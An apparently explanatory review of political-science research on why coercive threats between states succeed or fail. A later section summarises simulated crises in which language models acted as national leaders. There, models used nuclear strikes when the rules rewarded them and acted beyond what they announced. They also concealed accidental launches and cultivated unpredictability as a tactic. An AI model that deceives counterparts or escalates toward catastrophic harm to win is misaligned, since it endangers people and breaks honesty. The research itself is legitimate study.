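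In the other kind of crisis, where both sides saw the danger coming and stayed in, Downes and Glaser expect a mix of successes and failures that nobody could have predicted from the two sides' strength and interests. The outcome depends on whether the threatener can show, during the crisis, that it cares more than the target had thought. Such threats can therefore work even if the size of an arsenal doesn't predict which threats succeed. The theory also makes any particular case hard to forecast, so it is of limited use to a government that has just received a threat.

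### Threats that leave no record

Lists of threats may miss the most effective ones, because a government that can see what its neighbour would do to it may change its policy before anyone says a word. Sechser deliberately excludes unspoken demands. He thinks this omission matters fairly little for compellence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action, but much more for deterrence, since "do not invade" is often effective without anyone saying it.

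Lists of imposed sanctions have the same gap, because they include only cases in which the threat of sanctions had already failed. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that economic coercion often succeeds at the threat stage, so the sanctions that governments impose are the harder cases.

Success rates are an imperfect test of Schelling's claim that compellence is harder than deterrence. Paul Huth found in 1988 that threats to protect another country worked about 59 per cent of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found in 2002 that such threats between great powers worked half the time. Both rates are above the 41.4 per cent for compellent threats, as Schelling would have expected, but they mostly cover cases in which an attack already seemed imminent. Suppose 100 governments consider attacking a neighbour, and the neighbour's known defences and alliances deter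 80 of them. The other 20 mobilise, and explicit threats stop 12. The recorded success rate would be 60 per cent, although deterrence had prevented 92 of the 100 attacks.

The opposite error is just as possible. If some of those 12 were only on manoeuvres and never meant to attack, the threats didn't stop them, and the true rate is lower than 60 per cent. Lebow and Stein raised this objection to many of the cases Huth and Russett counted as successes. The problem is smaller for compellence, since a state seldom hands over a province it was about to give up anyway, and Sechser knows of no such case among his 210.

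In 1986 Walter Petersen collected deterrent and compellent threats and found that deterrence worked more often. But he assumed that every war between states began with a failed compellent threat. He therefore counted the surprise attack on Israel by Egypt and Syria in 1973 as a failed threat, even though they had demanded nothing first. He also treated the secret Soviet missiles in Cuba as a compellent threat, although the plan depended on the Americans not finding out until the missiles were ready. Sechser regards the difference between his own success rate for compellence and the rates for deterrence as only tentative support for the view that compellence is harder. A proper comparison would have to begin with the circumstances that lead governments to make each kind of threat.

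## Why states refuse threats

In Sechser's collection of military threats, the threatener outspent its target in 163 of 210 cases, yet most targets refused at least part of the demand. A target can believe a threat completely and still refuse. It may expect the same punishment if it complies, fear that giving in will bring more demands, or be too angry to give in. Much of the research on such refusals nevertheless assumes that the target doubted the threat.

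### Signals that cost something

If a government loses nothing by making a threat, it can make one whether or not it intends to fight, so the target learns nothing from hearing it. James Fearon asked in two articles how a government that does intend to fight could show it. The first, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), treats a crisis as a public contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate. Each escalation raises a leader's audience costs, the domestic political penalty for backing down, until neither leader is willing to do so. Fearon argued that democratic leaders usually face larger audience costs than dictators, which should make democratic leaders' threats easier to believe.

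James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he later backs down, such as making a public pledge. He sinks costs by spending money at the start that he can't recover whether or not he backs down, for example to move an army to the border.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a target can't tell which of two kinds of threatener it faces. The bluffer gets 5 if the target complies and -2 from punishing a refusal, as in the running example. The serious threatener cares much more about the dispute and gets 12 from compliance and 3 from punishing a refusal. Serious threateners are rare, so the target refuses unless it sees a signal that the threatener is serious. Even a convincing signal fails 20 per cent of the time, because some targets are more stubborn than expected.

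| Signal | Serious threatener's average payoff | Bluffer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| A public pledge that costs 3 to break | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| A mobilisation that costs 6 | 4.2 | -2 |

The mobilisation is convincing because only the serious threatener would pay for it, but the expense cancels most of the benefit. The pledge costs nothing when the target complies, so both threateners do better with it. But it also makes the bluffer fight after a refusal, because punishing now costs it 2 and backing down costs 3. One in five bluffers who make the pledge therefore ends up in a fight it didn't want, whereas a bluffer would never have mobilised. Similarly, in Fearon's own model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does.

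### Looking for audience costs

Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish a leader for bluffing. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), he asked Americans to judge an imaginary president's response to one country invading another. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in others he threatened to intervene and then didn't. Respondents thought worse of him if he made the threat, and their disapproval grew the further he escalated before backing down. They seem to have worried mainly about the country's reputation abroad.

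An audience's willingness to punish a bluff helps a threatener only if it is prepared to risk that punishment and the target understands that it has done so. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for signs of this in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argue that leaders usually avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches the leader's earlier words, and a national humiliation angers them even if the leader never made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments also don't seem to reason about democratic politics in the way the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard did find that audience costs played a secondary part in a few cases, where the public already favoured a hard line.

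The statistical evidence for the theory also proved weak. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined it in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). The datasets earlier researchers used contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind, and they didn't properly measure whether a threat had worked. In Sechser's own dataset, democracies were no more successful than other states. A selection effect could be hiding a democratic advantage, so the finding removes much of the support for the theory without refuting it.

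Comparing democracies with dictatorships may also be too crude. In *Statements of Resolve*, McManus measured how popular American presidents were and how hawkish the politicians who could block their policies were. Adversaries considered such factors when judging whether to believe a president. A comparison of regimes would treat a popular president with a hawkish Congress the same as an unpopular one with a dovish Congress.

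### When force is cheap

In her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain uses the idea of costly signals to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker states. Sechser reviews the book in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Since the later years of the Cold War, the United States has made war less burdensome for itself by relying on volunteers, contractors, drones, precise bombing and allies, and by borrowing to pay for it. Chamberlain argues that this has made American threats less informative. A government that can bomb another country with little sacrifice may threaten to do so even if it doesn't care much about the dispute, so the target learns little from the threat about how long that government would persist.

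In her data, American threats succeeded 55 per cent of the time during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards. But there are only 19 threats, 11 of them from the Cold War, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Sechser also disputes three of her six Cold War successes:

- **China, 1953.** Even if China received the nuclear warning that Eisenhower credited with ending the Korean War, it made no concessions that it had not already agreed to.
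- **Syria, 1970.** The United States sent ships to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Sechser says the ships were there to deter the Soviet Union from interfering if Israel joined the war, and that breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks.
- **North Vietnam, 1972.** North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after American bombers attacked Hanoi and Haiphong, but it had accepted nearly the same terms three months earlier. The United States had also had to carry out the threat.

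If all three count as failures, the success rate for the Cold War falls to 27 per cent and the contrast disappears. Sechser admits that the cases are ambiguous. The corrected figures leave Chamberlain's theory with little statistical support, but there are too few cases to show that costs make no difference.

He also finds the theory itself odd. If the United States can use force with little sacrifice, its adversaries should readily believe that it will, and another scholar, Amy Zegart, has argued that drones make American threats more credible for this reason. Chamberlain answers that adversaries believe the first strikes will come but doubt that the United States will persist after them. In her case studies, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both thought that the Americans might "drop a few bombs and go home".

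Sechser replies that in this case the Americans' signals were too clear. In 2011 President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops into Libya, so Gaddafi knew how far the United States would go. A long ground war was still obviously too expensive. A few days of bombing may have seemed less bad to Gaddafi than giving in. He could have believed the threat and still refused, so his refusal is poor evidence that he doubted it.

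### Doubts about being spared

Some targets believe the threat but doubt that complying will save them. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that military power makes both the belief and the doubt more likely. A strong state has a better chance of winning a war, so its threats are easier to believe. For the same reason, it can easily make another threat after the target has complied.

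Coercion can fail when a state expects to suffer the threatened harm even if it complies. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, Mao Zedong concluded that war with the United States was inevitable when American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, and he then dismissed American promises of restraint. Germany may have reasoned similarly when it resumed submarine attacks on American ships in early 1917. Scott Wolford argues that its leaders expected the United States to enter the war anyway, to protect the money it had lent to Germany's enemies.

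Iraq is the clearest example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that his government could meet 20, 50 or 70 per cent of their requirements and still have no guarantee against an American attack. In 2002 and 2003 the Bush administration refused to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his banned weapons. But Cebul and colleagues also mention evidence that Saddam expected other powers to restrain the United States. He may have refused because he doubted the assurance, the threat, or both. Chamberlain uses the same crisis to support her theory.

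Libya shows that assurances can help. In 2003 Gaddafi repeatedly asked for and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and he dismantled his nuclear programme. Eight years later the United States joined a military intervention against his government, so any leader who receives a similar offer now has reason to doubt it.

A strong state can't easily make itself weak, but it can develop a reputation for leaving compliant targets alone. Cebul and colleagues cite Otto von Bismarck, who annexed no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and later bound Germany through a series of treaties to reassure its neighbours. Such a reputation suggests that a state's aims are limited. It also gives the state something to lose, because exploiting one target would make the next harder to persuade.

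In March 2018 they tested these ideas on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to a group of islands administered by Japan, and threatens to harass American forces in the East China Sea if it refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger in the region and what China had done after agreeing in 2020 to divide another island chain with Vietnam. It had either kept to the agreement or pressed Vietnam for more. The table gives the average effects.

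| | Effect of a stronger China | Effect of a record of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that China will carry out its threat (5-point scale) | +0.40 | None detectable |
| Belief that China will leave American forces alone after a concession (5-point scale) | -0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand (4-point scale) | -0.18 | -0.29 |

The researchers estimate that a record of restraint made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist. It did not make the threat less believable, so restraint is useful to a state that wants to be both feared and trusted.

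The results for strength fit the theory less well. Strength made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, as predicted, but the first effect was about twice as large. Overall, a stronger China met less resistance, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the failures of powerful states that it was meant to help explain. Cebul and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, though they didn't test it. They argue that the typical respondent began unsure whether China meant its threat, which left plenty of room for strength to make it more convincing. Against a target that was already convinced, more strength might only damage the assurance.

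The respondents were also giving up islands that another country administered, which is easier than giving up one's own. The survey asked whether China would challenge the American military presence "at a later date" after a concession, so respondents who expected China to carry out its original threat anyway would have given the same answer as those who expected it to make a new demand.

The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the general problem the assurance dilemma. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), he argues that what makes a threat more believable often makes the assurance less so. Some of Schelling's devices for binding oneself have this drawback. A law that prevents a president from lifting sanctions makes it hard for him to back down after a refusal, but also hard to reward compliance.

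### Goliath's curse

A target may fear that even a threatener that keeps its word will return with a new demand. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) models bargaining in which a target that gives in loses some of its reputation for toughness. The target may therefore fight a war it expects to lose, to discourage the next demand. If the threatener understands this, it can compensate the target by asking for less or offering something in return, and the target will comply. Sechser argues that strong states are more likely to underestimate how much giving in would harm the target, so they offer too little.

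Cebul and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that a target refuses because it expects the threatener to pursue intolerable demands whatever the target does. The table compares the two explanations for a target that loses 3 by meeting each demand and 10 by being punished. In this example, refusing always brings punishment, and the target would meet any later demands.

| What the target expects | Total loss if it complies | Total loss if it refuses | What it does |
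|---|---|---|---|
| No further trouble | 3 | 10 | Complies |
| The same punishment sooner or later, whatever it does | 13 | 10 | Refuses |
| Three more demands if it complies, but none if it fights | 12 | 10 | Refuses |
| Three more demands, whatever it does | 12 | 19 | Complies |

Fear of further demands leads a target to refuse only if the target also thinks that fighting now will discourage those demands, as Sechser supposes, or that giving in will only postpone the fight, which is roughly the view of Cebul and colleagues.

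The threatener could still get its way against a target that fears three more demands, for instance by offering something worth more than 2 in return. But if it wrongly believes that the target expects only one more demand, it estimates the target's loss from complying at 6, sees no reason to offer anything, and is surprised when the target fights. A weak threatener is less likely to make this mistake. It probably can't come back for more, so its target has little reason to fear further demands, and the threatener has less to misjudge.

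The poor record of strong threateners in Sechser's collection fits this theory, though a selection effect could also explain it. Cebul and colleagues report that he later found targets resist more often when the threatener is nearby, can project its power or has attacked them before. Each of these makes future demands more likely. Each may also make the present threat more believable, which should lead targets to give in more often. Their resistance is therefore somewhat better evidence for the theory than a simple comparison of strong and weak states. Sechser acknowledges that he can't tell from his data what the targets were thinking.

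### Finland in 1939

In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser illustrates the theory with the Soviet threats against Finland. Stalin feared that Germany would attack Leningrad through Finland, so he demanded a naval base on the Hankö peninsula, a new border near the city, the use of Finnish ports and several islands. By Sechser's account, Soviet negotiators pointed to a map and kept asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw that the Soviets were trying to find out how much they would concede, and refused to cooperate.

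The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939. After more than three months of fighting, in which perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died, Finland asked for peace and gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded.

Finnish leaders had good grounds to fear that one concession would lead to another. The Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* says that Stalin invaded partly to replace the Finnish government with a puppet communist regime. He may have adopted this aim only after the negotiations failed. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year. Finland lost the war but remained independent.

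Stalin may also have asked for too much. He reduced his demands at several points and had chances to accept Finnish counteroffers, but he was confident that Finland wouldn't dare to fight and preferred to escalate. In his later chapter, Sechser offers a model in which powerful states fail because they demand too much, even if the target doesn't worry about its reputation. The threatener chooses how much to demand, and if the target refuses, they fight a war whose winner takes everything.

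Suppose the disputed territory is worth 10 to each side. Half the targets are stubborn and would lose only 1 from the fighting itself, and the other half are timid and would lose 4. The threatener can't tell them apart. It can make a modest demand that both kinds would accept, or a large one that only a timid target would accept. The table shows what each demand is worth to a strong threatener and to a weak one, again with invented numbers.

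| | Strong threatener | Weak threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 60% | 20% |
| Its own loss from fighting | 1 | 4 |
| Modest demand, which every target accepts | 7 | 3 |
| Large demand, which half of the targets accept | 10 | 6 |
| Average payoff from the large demand | 7.5 | 2 |

The strong threatener makes a large demand because a war wouldn't harm it much, and half of its threats fail. The weak threatener can't risk a war, so it makes a modest demand and always succeeds. The strong threatener still gains more than twice as much. By similar reasoning, threats should succeed more often against targets known to be stubborn, because threateners will ask them for less.

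Other scholars have blamed the size of demands. Phil Haun, for example, argues that the United States fails because it often demands regime change or valuable territory. Both his argument and Goliath's curse imply that a strong state that wants to avoid a war should ask for less than its strength seems to entitle it to. They differ over whether a small demand can still provoke a war. In Goliath's curse, a target worried about its reputation may fight over a single island if the next demand would be for something larger.

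### Threats that make the target angry

In all of these explanations, a target would be more willing to comply if it were surer that refusing would bring punishment and complying would not. But Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang point out in *Coercion and Provocation* (2021) that threats and attacks often seem to make a target less willing to comply, an effect they call provocation.

Suppose a target with a critical risk of 30 per cent sees a 40 per cent chance of punishment and is about to give in. To speed this up, the threatener carries out a small attack that kills several people. The target now puts the chance of further punishment at 60 per cent. But giving in to the killers would now feel like a loss of 7 instead of 3, which raises the critical risk to 70 per cent. The target refuses because the chance of punishment is now below its critical risk, even though the attack made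 the threat more believable.

Provocation is hard to identify in real crises. A government that becomes more stubborn after an attack may be calculating calmly, having learned that the attacker is more aggressive than it had thought. States that make threats are also more likely to use force against a target that was already determined to resist. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang tried to rule out such explanations with survey experiments in which Americans read about military incidents between the United States and China. Some incidents did make respondents more willing to stand firm, especially if people had died.

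This is better evidence that attacks provoke people than that words do. The survey respondents also faced no consequences for their defiance. Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that political elites are more patient than the general public and better at seeing a dispute from the opponent's side. If so, leaders may be harder to provoke than the respondents, although an elected leader who stays calm still has to deal with an angry public.

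Anger might help the threatener, though. Yoon (2024), in *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, argues that a leader who expresses anger seems less sensitive to the losses from fighting, which makes his threats easier to believe. But the target may then wonder whether the leader would stop if it complied, as it might with a leader who seems mad.

### American threats since 1970

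In *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, Glick-Unterman (2020) searched more than 124,000 archival documents for every verbal threat and military mobilisation that an American president had used since 1970 to compel another state. The results challenged theories about tying hands, sinking costs, reputation and assurances. Beyond a certain point, costlier signals went with fewer capitulations, whereas theories of costly signals predict that targets will give in more readily as signals become costlier.

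One explanation, suggested by case studies of the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, is that presidents tend to use their most expensive signals last, when coercion has probably already failed. By then they may be preparing for war, or trying to show the public and their allies that they have tried everything else.

This could make a useful signal look harmful. Suppose a president confronts 100 targets. A verbal warning persuades 30 of them, sending some ships persuades 20 of the remaining 70, and a full mobilisation persuades 5 of the last 50. The mobilisation has a success rate of 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the warning, even though it persuades five targets that the warning and the ships did not. Glick-Unterman's finding therefore doesn't show that a president would do better not to mobilise.

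For the same reason, the thesis is weaker evidence against the theories than it first appears. Its data also come from one powerful democracy, so they can't show whether democracies have an advantage over dictatorships or whether strong states do worse than weak ones. But they make it harder to argue that the United States fails because it risks or sacrifices too little when it signals its resolve.

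### Calculation and anger

A target is calculating if it refuses because it doubts the threat or the assurance, or because it wants to discourage further demands. It would comply if the threatener changed the target's expectations. A provoked target acts at least partly from passion, because pressure makes it want to resist. The distinction isn't always clear, however. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang explain provocation by concern for reputation as well as honour, and a government may protect its reputation for entirely practical reasons. Frank's theory of anger makes the distinction even harder to draw, because it treats a hot temper as a kind of commitment.

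A target can also misjudge a coercer's aims without being angry. Max Abrahms argues that terrorists seldom win concessions because people assume that anyone who uses extreme violence must have extreme aims. As Cebul and colleagues describe his theory, each attack makes the terrorists' threats more credible but their promises less credible. A calculating target might also doubt those promises, but here the doubt comes from a mental shortcut.

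The experiments show that both calculation and something like anger can affect how people respond to threats. When Cebul and colleagues described China as having a record of restraint, respondents became more willing to concede, as a calculating target would. In the other experiment, respondents became less willing to concede when an imaginary incident killed Americans. The two experiments used different scenarios and varied different factors, so they can't show which motive is stronger. Neither tested how a government responds when it risks losing a war.

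Historical cases separate the motives less well, because either fear or pride can lead a government to refuse the same demand. One clue is whether the target bargains, since a government that refuses out of anger has little reason to discuss how much it could safely concede. Finland's leaders debated at length which concessions would be worth making to lower the risk of war, and they made Stalin counteroffers. They seem to have been calculating, even if pride affected how much they were willing to give.

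## Automated retaliation and language models in simulated crises

When targets doubt a threat, they usually doubt that a person would carry it out. Schelling suggested handing the decision to an agent with different interests, but even a ruthless agent might hesitate to start a nuclear war. A threatener can try to remove this doubt by leaving the decision to a machine.

### The Doomsday Machine and Perimeter

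Herman Kahn described the extreme case of automated retaliation in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. His imaginary Doomsday Machine sits deep underground, and a computer connects it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If the sensors detect, say, five nuclear explosions, the machine destroys all human life. Kahn thought it would be a frightening and persuasive deterrent, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

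In the running example, the threatener gains 5 points from a machine that is certain to punish a refusal, but the machine may also fire by mistake. Suppose the threatener would lose 200 points from a launch, and let *a* be the chance that the machine fires at a target that has complied. The machine is then worth 5 − 200*a* points to the threatener, which is positive only if *a* is below 2.5 per cent. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.5 per cent a year, the total risk passes 2.5 per cent in the sixth year.

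The Soviet Union built a less drastic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. Perimeter may still be active in some form.

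Perimeter was only partly automatic, because a person still made the final decision. It was also a poor commitment device in Schelling's sense, since the Soviet government kept it secret. It was designed to allow retaliation after a surprise attack had killed the leaders.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American system for automated nuclear retaliation in 2019. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons leave a president too little time to respond. Critics often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system reported an American attack on 26 September 1983. He judged that the report was a computer error and didn't pass the warning on. A fully automatic system would have had no person to make that judgment. Schwartz and Horowitz add that hackers could attack such a system, and that nobody can train an AI system on data from real nuclear wars, because there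 have been almost none.

Some governments have promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. Russia's position is less clear. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count it among seven nuclear states that have promised human control in some form, but Schwartz and Horowitz say it has made no such pledge.

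### Whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version Putin would give the final order, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

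In the first two experiments, each participant read one version, assigned at random. The participants in the third were members of Parliament, and because there were so few of them, each read both versions. The table shows what changed when the threat was automatic.

| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
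|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | Lower, but perhaps by chance | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch if NATO holds back | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, the share of participants who strongly opposed attacking rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported an attack, so the threat failed to deter many of them. The second experiment left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may explain why the effect of the threat on support was less certain.

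In the first experiment, automation raised the risk of an accident, making refusing and complying more dangerous by about the same amount. By the critical-risk calculation, it should therefore hardly have changed anyone's decision. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might itself encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down gets the machine switched off, but Russia doesn't promise this in their scenario. NATO could hold back and still face a machine that might misread a radar signal.

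Commitment also doesn't easily explain the politicians' answers. They became less willing to attack even though they didn't think a nuclear response was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on the machine being more certain to fire than Putin.

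In all three experiments, participants learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the order was real and, in the automatic version, that the system was on. A real government would have to prove this to an enemy, and also prove that it couldn't quietly turn the system off again. The experiments skip this step, which would probably be the hardest in practice.

### Language models as national leaders

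*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes simulated crises in which large language models took the place of the leaders. These models are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Payne used GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

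The two invented states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis in writing and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at once. Each saw the other's announcement and action together, only on the following turn, so announcements could build or damage a reputation even though they were not binding.

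At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once it was choosing nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced.

Threats seldom made the other side retreat. Opponents chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to using them. Payne gives 18 per cent for actions that involved at least a tactical nuclear strike, though the appendix has a separate count of only 4 retreats in 28 such cases, or 14 per cent. Opponents retreated after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats, or 27 per cent, about the same rate as for nuclear actions overall. GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats, so the figure mostly reflects how opponents responded to that one model,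 which often did not do what it said it would.

These rates look low beside the 41.4 per cent in Sechser's collection, especially since Sechser required full compliance and Payne counted any step down. The comparison doesn't show that the threats were useless, however, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents stepped down after ordinary conventional moves.

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest option the models chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Payne classes this as the status quo, although an army that had advanced would have to withdraw to return to its earlier position.

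### What the scoring rewarded

Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to give in, or that their reasoning treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation, but the rules of the game offer a simpler explanation.

Each option had a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher-valued option gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. A tactical nuclear strike, worth 450, therefore gained a lot of territory against a full conventional assault, worth 80. The models received descriptions of the options and could see the resulting changes in territory, but not the values.

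A side that made a concession lost ground and got nothing in return. The game had no settlements, and a threatener had no way to promise that it would stop, so a calculating target had little reason to give in. The instructions also discouraged restraint, telling the models in one scenario that backing down would cause their allies to defect, and in another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction".

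The scoring also meant that one side could win a nuclear war by launching alone, although the game ended in mutual destruction if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Schelling's brinkmanship depends on a disaster that both sides want to avoid. Nuclear fighting in Payne's game wore down both sides' forces, but the number of people killed did not affect who won. Threats to destroy cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded a small strike followed by a large threat.

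### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win. The table excludes games in which a model played itself.

| | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
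| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. When there was no deadline, its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, then made a limited strike and won.

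Backward induction explains much of this. On the final turn, a losing side can't recover by waiting, and its opponent has no later turn to punish it. Payne attributes the model's usual restraint to training in which people rate its answers, and concludes that such training creates a high threshold rather than a firm prohibition. That is possible, but two of the four deadline scenarios also described a threat to the nation's survival, and Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

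The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, such as several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the third.

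The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none did. Opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the common human error of blaming people's character for what their circumstances caused. Staying silent may also have been sensible, because it is hard to believe a player that calls a nuclear strike a mistake when it often does more than it announces. In some of their notes, the models also treated an accident as a useful way to seem reckless.

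Gemini went furthest in acting unpredictable, and its output repeatedly described this unpredictability as a tool. Payne presents it as the madman of the tournament. But the instructions described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable, dramatic and intuitive "with bravado", so a model playing that leader was partly following its instructions. Acting unpredictable also didn't bring Gemini success, since it won only a third of its games.

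Each model behaved fairly distinctively whichever state it led, which suggests that the role alone didn't cause the differences between models. With only 21 games, though, a single result can change a win rate by several percentage points. Payne didn't have people play under the same rules, so the results can't show whether they would have been more restrained. All three companies have since released newer models.

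### The same model under different rules

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that language models escalated conflicts among invented countries in wargames, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. These earlier experiments used much older models.

In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues published a test in which language models faced no opponent and received no score. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real country and chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8 to 22 per cent of the answers recommended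 a nuclear threat, but fewer than 2 per cent recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

Another study from the same month found nearly the opposite. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put nine models in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, that a launch would win immediately and that there would be no retaliation. Five of the nine launched in most cases, even when their side was certain to win without launching.

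GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so it shows how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against an armed opponent | At least once in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns, most territory wins | At least once in every game |
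| Touchent | Last round, and a launch wins without retaliation | 93 to 100% of answers |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Still, GPT-5.2 used them most where the rules made them the surest way to win. Alarming language seems to have less effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear threats or use only 4.2 percentage points more often.

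Neither of the newer studies can show whether a threat works, since no opponent responds to the model's choice, but both show how easily that choice can change. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when on the winning side, launched 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93 per cent.

A language model can change its recommendation when asked the same question again. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Recommendations also varied with the state being advised, and nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea but about 10 per cent for the United States. Each of Payne's games involved dozens of such choices,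 so a second run of the same 21 games could well have produced different winners.

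## What the record implies for AI agents that refuse threats

Companies are beginning to use AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, and these agents may come to threaten one another. Most military threats between states fail to win full compliance. But a threat that usually fails can still be worth making, and states have had reasons for refusing that may not apply to software, so this record doesn't establish that an AI agent should refuse to give in.

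### How often a threat has to work

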